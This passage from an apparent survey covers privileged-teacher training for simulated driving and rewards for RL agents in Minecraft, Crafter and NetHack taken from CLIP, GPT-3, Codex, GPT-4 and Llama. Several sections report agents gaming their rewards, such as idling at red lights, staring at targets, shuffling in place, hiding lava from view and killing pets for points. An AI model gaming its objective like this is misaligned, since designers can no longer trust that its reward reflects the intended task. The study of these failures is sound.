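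On the original CARLA test with traffic, in the new town but familiar weather, the student completed 99% of trips, compared with 38% for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' imitation policy. That test counts a trip as a success even if the car hits something or runs a red light. The stricter NoCrash benchmark ends a trip as a failure after any collision above a set force, according to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In NoCrash's dense traffic, with both town and weather new, the student completed 85% of trips, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

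CARLA's next version changed the graphics and the pedestrians' behaviour. In that version, the student completed 39% of these trips, its teacher 45% and the autopilot 59%, so the teacher was now the main limit in heavy traffic. On empty streets, the teacher completed every trip. The student did too in familiar weather, but it completed only 70% in new weather, so the problem there was vision.

### Roach: a coach trained by reinforcement learning

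A teacher that imitates the autopilot is unlikely to drive much better than the autopilot. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their teacher, Roach, by reinforcement learning (RL), without demonstrations. Roach also sees an overhead map and outputs one probability distribution over steering and another over acceleration.

In early attempts the agent learned to stand still, because that earned the most reward. Zhang and colleagues solved this partly by adding a term to the training loss. If a drive ended because the car crashed or ran a red light, the term pushed the agent's actions in the last 100 steps towards braking. If the car had got stuck, it pushed them towards accelerating. Training Roach took 10 million steps, about a week on one machine with a single graphics processor.

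In the NoCrash test with dense traffic, a new town and new weather, Roach completed 83% of trips and the researchers' improved autopilot completed 81%. Their driving scores, which multiply the share of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction, differed more. Roach scored 90 and the autopilot 70, mainly because the autopilot waited too long at junctions and then ran red lights.

Because Roach is a neural network, a student can learn from more than its chosen actions:

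- **Action distributions.** The student matches Roach's probabilities using the KL divergence, as in policy distillation. A wide distribution can show that several steering angles would do.
- **Values.** Roach estimates its total future reward, which reflects how dangerous the situation is. The student learns to predict this number as a side task.
- **Features.** These are the 256 numbers that Roach computes shortly before choosing an action. The overhead map does not show the weather, so a student that reproduces the features from camera images has to learn to disregard rain and glare.

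All the students below trained for five rounds of DAgger. They were tested in somewhat lighter traffic, again in a new town and new weather.

| Driver | Trips completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Student copying the autopilot's actions | 31% | 43 |
| Student copying Roach's actions | 57% | 66 |
| Student copying Roach's action distributions | 74% | 79 |
| Student copying distributions and features | 87% | 88 |
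| Autopilot | 91% | 79 |
| Roach | 95% | 96 |

The better teacher added 23 points to the driving score, and the richer signals added another 22. Part of the first gain came from a graphics fault in this version of CARLA, which drew puddles incorrectly. Their reflections stopped the autopilot's student about 19 times per kilometre, compared with 3 times for the student that copied Roach's actions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Roach's more natural driving.

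Learning to predict values sped up training when the student also copied features, but otherwise had no clear benefit. Copying features made the student worse at first. Roach's features depend on the planned route, which appears on its map, but the part of the student's network that had to reproduce them received no route information. Copying features helped once the researchers fed the navigation command into that part of the network, so the fourth row of the table also includes this change.

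In dense traffic the best student completed 78% of trips, close to Roach's 83%, while the autopilot's student completed 28%.

### Harder tests and stronger teachers

Later versions of CARLA stage many more hazards, and two sets of routes have become common. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, covering 44 kinds of situation. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, with other traffic at up to 80 km/h. Both use a driving score for each route:

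$$\text{DS} = \text{RC} \times \prod_j p_j$$

The score is RC, the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor $p_j$ for each infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits another car and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Some evaluations also penalise slow driving and others report it separately, so the same model can have two different Bench2Drive scores.

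Think2Drive is an RL-trained driver that practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) reports that it reached expert-level driving in the newer CARLA after three days of training on one graphics processor. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Think2Drive from its published description, and their version scored only 7 on Longest6 v2, while their rebuilt Roach scored 22. These were reconstructions tested on different routes, so the low score doesn't refute Think2Drive's original result, but it shows how hard that result is to repeat.

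Jaeger and colleagues blame much of the trouble with earlier RL drivers on their rewards. Roach's reward included points for driving at the right speed, as computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earned points for as long as the light stayed red. Some agents learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red. CaRL's reward leaves no room for this:

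$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

At each step the agent earns the percentage of the route it has just covered. Factors between 0 and 1 reduce this amount for faults such as speeding. Colliding or running a red light deducts another point (*T* = 1) and ends the drive. The whole route is worth 100 points, however long the car takes.

CaRL's reward gives little guidance at each step, and it worked worse than Roach's when the agent learned from small batches of experience. It worked better with larger batches, and CaRL reached 64 on Longest6 v2 after 300 million steps. The reward closely follows the driving score, so CaRL trained on almost exactly what the test measures.

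PDM-Lite, a hand-written driver, still scored 73. It reads from the simulator which hazard is coming and how the designers configured it, then applies a rule made for that hazard. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such rules for all the rare events on real roads, and suggest treating PDM-Lite as a labelling tool. They tested CaRL as a driver but did not use it to train a camera-based student.

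### The pedestrian behind the van

A teacher with perfect information can give labels that the student's input doesn't explain. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, about to step out. The teacher brakes because it gets the pedestrian's position from the simulator. The student is then trained to brake in response to a camera image that shows only a van.

For example, 100 images of parked vans may look alike to the student, although 20 of them have a hidden pedestrian. The teacher's target speed is 0 in those 20 and 30 km/h in the other 80. A student trained to minimise the squared error learns the average, 24 km/h, so it slows down for every parked van and still passes the hidden pedestrians at 24 km/h. A student trained on the absolute error, as in Learning by Cheating, learns the median of 30 km/h and does not slow down for any of them. A large network might also learn a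 chance correlation in the data, such as one between the colour of the vans and the hidden pedestrians, and brake only for white vans.

DAgger cannot fix this, because the teacher still sees the pedestrian when it labels the student's drives. A sensible driver who can't see behind the van would slow down a little and watch the gap. The teacher never demonstrates this caution, because it can always see what is behind the van. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns that a driver with perfect information can be unsafe to imitate.

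They call this problem visibility asymmetry and describe two related ones. The teacher knows the exact speeds of other cars, so it can pull through gaps that are too tight for a student working from estimates. It also has the full route, while the student gets only a single target point some distance ahead. Students steered straight at this point, even when there was an obstacle in between.

Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite to create LEAD, a teacher whose behaviour suits its student. LEAD ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, with allowances for darkness and weather. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even when an exact forecast predicts no collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. In the van example, it would begin to brake when the pedestrian came into view, so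 the label would match the image.

Changing the teacher raised the student's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, with the same student network and amount of data. LEAD itself drives about as well as PDM-Lite, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from. The experiment introduced the changes for visibility and for uncertain speeds together, so the effect of hidden pedestrians alone is unknown.

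Changing how the student received route information raised the scores further. Removing a small component that introduced the target point too late in the network raised the Longest6 v2 score to 40.7 and the Bench2Drive score to 87.3. Giving the student three route points instead of one raised them to 42.1 and 89.3.

Another remedy is to train the teacher and student together, so that the teacher adapts to what the student can see. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for large driving simulations, because it usually needs resource-intensive interaction with the simulator and a teacher that gradient-based training can adjust. Gradient-based training cannot adjust a set of hand-written rules. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes other methods that combine copying a privileged teacher with ordinary RL.

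### Scores for learned and rule-based teachers

These figures come from Nguyen et al. and Jaeger et al. TransFuser v6, the final LEAD-trained student, uses more data, a larger image network and radar. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions.

| Driver | Origin | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes without infractions | Longest6 v2 score |
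|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |
| LEAD teacher | Hand-written rules | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |
| CaRL | RL | – | – | 64 |
| Roach, rebuilt | RL | – | – | 22 |
| TransFuser v6 | Student of LEAD | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| SimLingo | Student of PDM-Lite | 85.1 | 67.2% | 22 |

The best student in the table learned from a rule-based teacher that was not itself trained, so this automated teaching is AI feedback only in a loose sense. Rule-based teachers remain in use. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, trained on about 3 million frames of PDM-Lite's driving.

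TransFuser v6 is within two points of its teacher on Bench2Drive's driving score but about ten points behind in the share of routes driven without infractions. On a short route, an error near the end lowers the driving score only slightly. The gap is far wider in Town13, where routes average 12 kilometres. On a version of the driving score adjusted for distance, PDM-Lite gets 58.5 and the student gets 4.0, or 14.7 if its training data include the town. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to copying recorded demonstrations and suggest DAgger or RL as the next step.

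### Learned teachers and real camera images

Two projects from 2026 use RL-trained teachers for students that work with real images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a teacher by self-play, with copies of one policy driving all the cars. The student then drove every car in a fast simulator that draws road users as plain boxes. From each moment, a parallel copy of the simulation showed the path the teacher would have taken. This is DAgger with training examples from every car. Afterwards the researchers retrained only the image-processing part of the student, using pairs of simulated and real images.

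The student scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. A simpler network that proposes only one path scored 33.2 when trained by the teacher and 20.7 when trained on human driving. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the main student scored 21.6, lower than the 32.5 of its human-trained counterpart.

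In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi used RL to train a privileged teacher in scenes taken from real driving logs. For each logged moment, the teacher drove on from the recorded positions, and a camera-only student learned to predict the resulting path from the recorded images. In a controlled comparison on NAVSIM, students that copied the teacher's paths scored 93.6, compared with 93.9 for students that copied human paths. The score rose to 94.4 only when the team added the teacher's paths to alternative destinations. The differences are small, but they fit the pattern Chen and colleagues found in 2019, that the teacher is useful because it can show what to do in situations the recordings don't cover.

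The final student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. It scored higher because it made faster progress, and it did slightly worse than the humans on the measures for collisions and staying on the road. The student proposes 64 paths and chooses among them with a component trained to predict NAVSIM's own scoring rules, so NAVSIM is not an independent test of its driving. In HUGSIM it scored 46.6, or 39.4 when trained without an extra 237,000 simulated scenes.

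Xiaomi has also put a version of the teacher on a small fleet of real cars, where onboard detection and mapping software supplies the information that the simulator gave it in training. The team reports demonstrating it on a crowded city road. The camera-only student's results all come from recordings and simulators.

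## Pretrained models as a source of reward in games, 2022 to 2023

Stockfish can play chess and Roach can drive, so each can show a student what to do. In 2022 and 2023, researchers began to take rewards from models that could not play the game in question, but had learned about it, or about the world in general, from text, images and video on the internet. Such a model can still be useful because recognising that a task is done, such as shearing a sheep, is easier than doing it. In principle, it can reward any task that a person can put into words, without a new teacher for each one. However, it has learned about the game only from what people have shown or written, and an agent in training does many things that nobody has filmed or described.

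### Similarity between a video and a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them on captioned images so that an image and its own caption have embeddings that point in similar directions. If the caption is a task description and the image is what the agent sees, the degree of match can serve as a reward. *Preference VLM* (2025) gives the usual formula:

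$$r_t = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}$$

Here *l* is the task description, $o_t$ is the image at step *t*, and $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the text and image networks. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but in a two-number example with text embedding (3, 4) and image embedding (4, 3), the reward is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If the image embedding is (4, −3) instead, the reward is 0.

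Fan and colleagues adapted CLIP to Minecraft by training it on 640,000 short YouTube clips, each paired with the commentary from the same moment. The resulting model, MineCLIP, takes the agent's last 16 frames as input instead of a single image, so it can detect movement.

The raw similarity is hard to use as a reward because nobody knows what value counts as success. MineCLIP therefore compares the clip with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with several other descriptions, such as "milk a cow". It converts the similarities into probabilities, and the reward is

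$$r = \max\left(P_G - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where $P_G$ is the probability of the goal and *N* is the number of descriptions. With four descriptions, a random guess would give the goal 25%, so a probability of 60% earns 0.35 and anything below 25% earns nothing. This subtraction matters a great deal. With it, the agent succeeded in 83.5% of its cow hunts, and without it in none.

The formula worked badly for objects that stay still. Agents learned to stare at a portal without walking up to it, because the view alone earned a reward at every step. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in probability since the previous step. Over a whole game these changes add up to the final probability minus the first one, so staring earns nothing. This second formula failed completely on the cow hunt, so people still had to choose a suitable reward for each group of tasks.

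Agents in training also jerk their view around, unlike the players in the videos, and this made MineCLIP's rewards much less reliable. The researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes in action.

The table shows how often agents succeeded at eight tasks that the game can check. The agents in the MineCLIP column also received the game's own reward for success.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Original CLIP |
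|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37.2% | 44.6% | 7.2% | 0% |

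MineCLIP raised the average success rate by 30 percentage points, with every success confirmed in the game. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards, which used exact distances from the simulator. But they tested only eight tasks, with three training runs for each, and results often varied widely between runs, so their test could easily have missed a real difference. The hand-written reward did clearly better on the two sheep tasks.

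In the four creative tasks, such as laying a carpet, MineCLIP was the only source of reward and was also used to judge success. On 200 attempts per task that people had labelled as successes or failures, it scored at least 97 out of 100 on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed successes and false alarms. On videos of people building a house, it scored only 64. Good agreement with human labels on a fixed set of attempts is encouraging, but an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score may behave in ways not found in that set.

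### Larger models give better rewards

In the Minecraft tasks, agents trained with rewards from the original CLIP did worse than agents given no extra reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, had more success with CLIP models that had no extra training on the agent's surroundings. Their agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house called Playhouse, and opened apps on a simulated Android phone. Household objects and app screens presumably look more like CLIP's training images than Minecraft's animals do.

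Their reward is a yes-or-no decision:

$$p = \frac{e^{s_g/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}, \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p > \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The similarity between the image and the goal is $s_g$, and the sum covers the goal and a set of alternative goals. Rusu and colleagues used the same conversion, with a temperature τ, to turn an Atari-playing agent's Q-values into probabilities. Suppose the goal has a similarity of 0.30 and two alternatives have 0.25 and 0.20. With a temperature of 0.05, the goal's probability is 67%, so the agent would receive a reward of 1 if the threshold β were 50%. The attempt ends as soon as the agent receives the reward, so it cannot collect more by continuing to look at the goal.

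Baumli and colleagues trained the agents only on CLIP's reward and evaluated them using the simulator's exact record of success. Success rose with the reward but stayed somewhat below it. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, but their results don't show whether longer training would lead to it.

They also compared CLIP models with between 200 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The larger models recognised success more accurately in recorded attempts, and the agents they trained completed more tasks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a simulated humanoid, which learned the study's showcase tasks only with the largest CLIP model then publicly available. Researchers can therefore expect better models to provide better rewards without collecting new data about the game.

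The wording of the goal also affected the results. Agents trained with "Screenshot of [app] on Android" performed better than those trained with "Open [app]", probably because captions tend to describe what is in a picture.

Similarity remains a rough measure of progress. *Preference VLM* plots the reward over an expert's demonstration of a robot task and finds that the reward only partly follows the expert's progress. The paper adjusts the model with human feedback to correct this.

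### GPT-3 as a judge

A language model without vision can still judge a written account of a game. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a description of the game, the user's objective and an account of what the agent had done. They then asked whether the agent had met the objective. "Yes" became a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. They tried this in three kinds of game:

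- **Ultimatum Game.** One player proposes how to split some money. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user would reject, such as those below 30%.
- **Matrix games.** Each player makes one choice, and a table gives the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objectives were well-known ideas such as equality or the highest total payoff.
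- **DealOrNoDeal.** Two players negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agent had to learn a style, such as stubborn or competitive, from three example negotiations with short explanations.

Kwon and colleagues also wrote an exact rule for every objective, which they used to measure accuracy and to train a comparison agent. The baseline was GPT-3 without the objective in the matrix games, and a small classifier trained on the user's examples in the other two games.

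| Game | Correct labels, baseline | Correct labels, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, baseline | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

GPT-3's lead over the classifier came partly from the explanations, which the classifier could not use. With ten examples and no explanations, the two labelled the Ultimatum Game about equally well. With a single example, GPT-3 did well only if the user explained it, and its labelling accuracy was about 32 points lower without the explanation. In the negotiation game, the classifier would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3.

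Labelling accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. An agent can do better than its judge in a matrix game, where several outcomes may satisfy an objective. GPT-3 often missed some of them, but the agent needs to find only one. An agent can also do worse than its judge, as happened in the negotiation game when the objective was to avoid repeating a proposal. The classifier answered "no" about 96% of the time. Since about 70% of the negotiations did contain repeats, its labels were roughly as accurate as GPT-3's, but its agent did much worse than GPT-3's because it almost never received a reward.

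GPT-3 may have recognised some of the matrix games from its training data. When the researchers shuffled which choices led to which payoffs, its accuracy fell for most objectives. Testing an AI judge only on famous games may therefore overstate its accuracy.

In a trial, ten people chose a negotiating style and gave their own examples of it. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.6 for agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed. They gave these ratings without GPT-3's help, but agents trained on reversed answers are a weak comparison.

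### Goals suggested by a language model

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had the language model choose the goals as well. Their method, ELLM, trains an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with achievements such as placing a crafting table. The agent receives no reward from the game during pretraining.

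At every step, OpenAI's Codex receives a text description of the agent's surroundings and a list of verbs, and suggests what to do next. Software that reads the game's internal state writes a caption for what the agent has just done. A smaller language model, *E*, then turns the caption *c* and each suggested goal $g_i$ into embeddings, and the reward is the cosine similarity again, this time between two texts:

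$$r = \begin{cases}\max_i\, \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each goal counts only once per game, so the agent can't earn rewards by repeating an easy one.

ELLM's agent unlocked about six achievements per game. An agent with exact rewards for every sensible goal unlocked nine, and methods that reward novelty unlocked fewer than three. One of those methods rewarded any new combination of verb and object, sensible or not, and recognised them with exact code rather than a language model. Its low score suggests that most of ELLM's advantage over it came from Codex's choice of goals. Du and colleagues made the game somewhat easier for all the agents, for example by strengthening their attacks.

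About a third of Codex's suggestions were poor, but they did not all do the same damage:

| Type of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

An impossible goal, such as building a house, is harmless because the agent never earns the reward. Pointless goals are worse because the agent can earn rewards for them. The modified game lets it attempt actions such as eating a zombie, and almost a third of all rewards went to behaviour that made no sense. The agent still made progress, perhaps because each pointless goal could be rewarded only once per game.

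The agent may never learn a skill that the language model fails to suggest. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the reward did not encourage the agent to make one. Du and colleagues propose combining ELLM with a novelty reward, which could help the agent discover skills that the language model leaves out.

Wrong captions hurt performance less. When the researchers replaced the exact captions with those from a trained network, which often reported achievements that had not happened, the agent unlocked fewer achievements but still did fairly well. The language model's errors more clearly hurt performance in Housekeep, a simulation of tidying a house. ELLM's agents did much better in the two rooms where the model recognised more than 85% of the right places for objects than in the two where it recognised 50% and 67%.

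### Reward functions written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. The best-known early example, from robotics, is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulator and asks for a reward function. Eureka trains a robot with each of 16 versions, keeps the best one, and gives a summary of the training to GPT-4, which then writes 16 more. After five rounds, its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

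The comparison favours Eureka in one respect, because the researchers ran the whole search five times per task and so generated up to 400 candidate rewards, compared with a single human one. Eureka also needs an exact measure of success to choose among them.

Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Auto MC-Reward*, presented a similar method for Minecraft in 2024. It divides the work between three roles, all played by GPT-4:

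1. The Reward Designer writes the function in Python. The function can use the distance to each type of block in view, the agent's health, its past positions and changes in what it is carrying.
2. The Reward Critic checks the code for errors and can send it back up to three times. In one case, the Designer might penalise contact with "magma", although the game's name for it is "lava", and the penalty would never apply.
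3. After training, the Trajectory Analyzer reads the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests changes.

The Designer does not have to decide how large each reward should be. It writes one function for final outcomes, such as success or death, and another for progress along the way, and only their signs count:

$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{outcome}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{progress})$$

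In the search for diamonds underground, the reward function changed over three rounds. At first it rewarded movement, and the agent collected the reward by shuffling back and forth. Training discounts rewards by 1% per step, so an agent that receives 0.1 at every step forever has a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times the reward for a diamond. The Analyzer detected the repeated positions, and the Designer changed the code to reward only places the agent had not visited.

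The agent then kept dying in lava, even though the code already penalised any loss of health. The Analyzer suggested a specific penalty, and the Designer subtracted reward whenever lava was in view. The agent began looking up or down to keep the lava out of view, which also stopped it from exploring. In the third round, the Designer added a penalty for looking too far up or down. The agent could then avoid the penalties only by turning left or right, and it tunnelled around the lava and kept searching.

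The agent hacked its reward twice in three rounds, and both times the fix came from reading what it had done. The final code still has oddities, such as giving no reward for approaching a diamond beside lava, because a step towards the diamond adds 1 to the progress function and visible lava subtracts 1.

Li and colleagues tested each role on this task. The agent started with a policy trained by imitation that already found diamonds in 38.9% of attempts.

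| Reward | Diamonds found | Lava escapes |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 46.8% |
| Success reward only | 0.5% | 0% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| Designer | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| Designer and Critic | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 70.0% |

The first reward GPT-4 wrote made the agent slightly worse, and the gain came from checking and revising it. MineCLIP hardly helped underground, because the tunnels look much alike. It did far better when the agent had to find a tree on an open plain, with a success rate of 65.6%, compared with 73.4% for Auto MC-Reward.

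Auto MC-Reward's agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of games in a forest, starting with nothing and making all the necessary tools.

| Player | Method | Obtained a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | RL with a learned world model | 0.01% |
| DEPS | Language-model planner with a learned controller | 0.6% |
| VPT | Imitation and RL | 20.0% |
| Li and colleagues' starting policy | Imitation | 28.8% |
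| Auto MC-Reward | Imitation and RL | 36.5% |
| People | – | 50.0% |
| GITM | Language-model planner with a hand-written controller | 55.0% |

The rewards written by GPT-4 account for 7.7 percentage points of the 36.5%. Most of the rest comes from imitating about 153 hours of play by GITM, a system that reads the surrounding blocks directly from the game. Li and colleagues' agent sees only images and its own coordinates, so GITM served as a privileged teacher, much like those used in driving. On open plains, where trees are scarce, the imitation policy never obtained a diamond, and the new rewards raised its success rate to 28.1%. The comparison with the other systems is rough because the systems receive different information about the game.

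### What the models see, how often they run and how they fail

| Method | What the model receives | How often it runs | How an agent can earn undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | The last 16 frames and descriptions of the goal and its alternatives | Every step | By looking at the target without acting |
| GPT-3 as judge | The objective and a written account of the game | Once per game, or in advance for the simplest games | Through outcomes that GPT-3 misjudges |
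| ELLM | Text descriptions of the surroundings and the latest action | Every step | Through pointless goals or false captions |
| Auto MC-Reward | The task, the available variables and failed attempts | Between rounds of training | Through gaps in the code |

Of the four methods, only MineCLIP computes reward from screen images. The other three depend on software that extracts facts from the game, which is easy in a simulator and much harder elsewhere. For example, Auto MC-Reward could not reward an agent for building a good haunted house, because no variable in the game records whether a building looks haunted.

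Code has the advantage of being readable. A particular line caused the back-and-forth shuffling, and the Designer could change that line without affecting the rest. An undeserved reward from MineCLIP is harder to trace and fix because its cause lies somewhere among the model's 150 million parameters.

Code also takes far less computation to run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, call asking a language model at every step "computationally prohibitive", whereas the cost of GPT-4 in Auto MC-Reward was negligible compared with the cost of training. Their method writes reward code in separate modules, so that useful parts can be kept when the rest changes. It beat earlier reward-writing systems by 25.2% on simulated walking and similar tasks and by 6.6% on handling objects. In NetHack, Motif reduces computation by collecting a language model's preferences before the agent starts to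 train. In driving, REvolve also uses rewards written as code, and VLM-RL uses similarity.

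## Rewards built from a language model's preferences in NetHack, 2023 to 2025

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) collected all of a large language model's judgements before training and fitted a small reward model to them. The small model then supplied the reward at every step. NetHack suits this approach because it reports many events in short text messages, such as "You kill the newt!", which a language model can judge without seeing the screen or knowing which keys the player pressed.

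### From pairs of messages to a reward

Motif has three phases: comparing messages, fitting the reward model and training the agent. The messages came from an ordinary RL agent trained for a billion steps to maximise the game's score. The researchers recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, in ten separate training runs, so the play ranged from beginner to fairly competent. They drew 500,000 pairs of moments from these recordings.

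The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, compared the messages in each pair. The prompt instructed it to describe its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages and then answer "1", "2" or "None". The prompt also included a hint to prefer play that raises the score, such as killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

In one pair, the messages were "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone.", which appears when the player bumps into a wall. Llama chose the first message, reasoning that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet might help in combat. The first reason is wrong because a staircase up leads back towards the surface, but the choice is still sensible. Between a blank message and "It's solid stone.", Llama answered "None".

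The reward model reads only the message. It learns from Llama's answers by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln P(A \succ B) & \text{if Llama chose } A\\ -\ln P(B \succ A) & \text{if Llama chose } B\\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln P(A \succ B) + \ln P(B \succ A)\right] & \text{if Llama chose neither}\end{cases}$$

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first two cases are the usual penalty for a comparison, and only the third is new. Suppose the reward model gives the helmet message a reward of 1 and the stone message 0. If Llama chose neither, the loss is 0.81. This loss is lowest (0.69) when the two rewards are equal, so training on these answers moves the rewards closer together. The option to choose neither also keeps some of Llama's guesses out of the data.

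Before training the agent, the researchers rescale the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then apply two more adjustments:

$$r(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^3} & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\phi(m)$ is the rescaled reward for message *m*, and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold ε is the median reward, so messages that fall below it receive no reward.

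For example, suppose the message "You kill the newt!" has a rescaled reward of 1.6. The agent gets 1.6 for its first newt, 0.2 for the second and 0.06 for the third, and the total stays below 1.93 however many newts it kills. If "It's solid stone.", the message for bumping into a wall, has a rescaled reward of −0.5, the agent gets 0 for it because −0.5 is below the median.

The threshold removes some of the noise in Llama's preferences, but it also removes the differences between messages in the lower half of the ranking. Messages about kicking a pet kitten were among the lowest-ranked, but they give the agent a reward of zero, the same as any other message in that half.

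The count was essential. Llama's preferences favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful in NetHack, but the agent could not use these items with its restricted set of actions. Without the count, it looped endlessly, trying to interact with them.

### What Motif's agents learned

During RL, the agent receives either Motif's reward alone or a weighted sum of Motif's reward and the task's reward. An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The game computes the score, so the evaluation did not rely on Llama.

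Training on Motif's reward worked better than training on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried downstairs, because each new level brought points and gold, and it met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Motif also rewarded messages such as "The door opens.", which earn no points but often come before something that does. The agent therefore had less to work out for itself about which early actions lead to later success.

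Klissarov and colleagues also trained an agent that received the same reward for every message. It performed far worse than Motif, so Motif's gain depended on which messages Llama preferred. Motif still did well without the prompt's one-sentence hint about monsters, gold and stairs, but the hint raised its score significantly.

Motif made the most difference in tasks with rare rewards. In tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task's reward never succeeded, even with the novelty bonus that Küttler and colleagues had used, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. In the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster than those given the novelty bonus but ended with a lower success rate.

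The agents also treated their pets differently. A NetHack player starts with a pet that helps fight monsters. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to kill for points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Motif's reward. The second figure varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

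Larger language models gave better rewards. Agents reached the third level more often with rewards from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than from the 7-billion version, and more often still with the 70-billion version.

Because the reward depends on a prompt, a person can change the agent's style of play by changing a sentence in the prompt and having Llama relabel the pairs. The table compares three agents trained this way with one trained using the prompt without hints.

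| Agent | Instruction to Llama | Change in behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Prefer gold; avoid combat and stairs | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Prefer going down; avoid combat and gold | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Prefer combat; avoid gold and stairs | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

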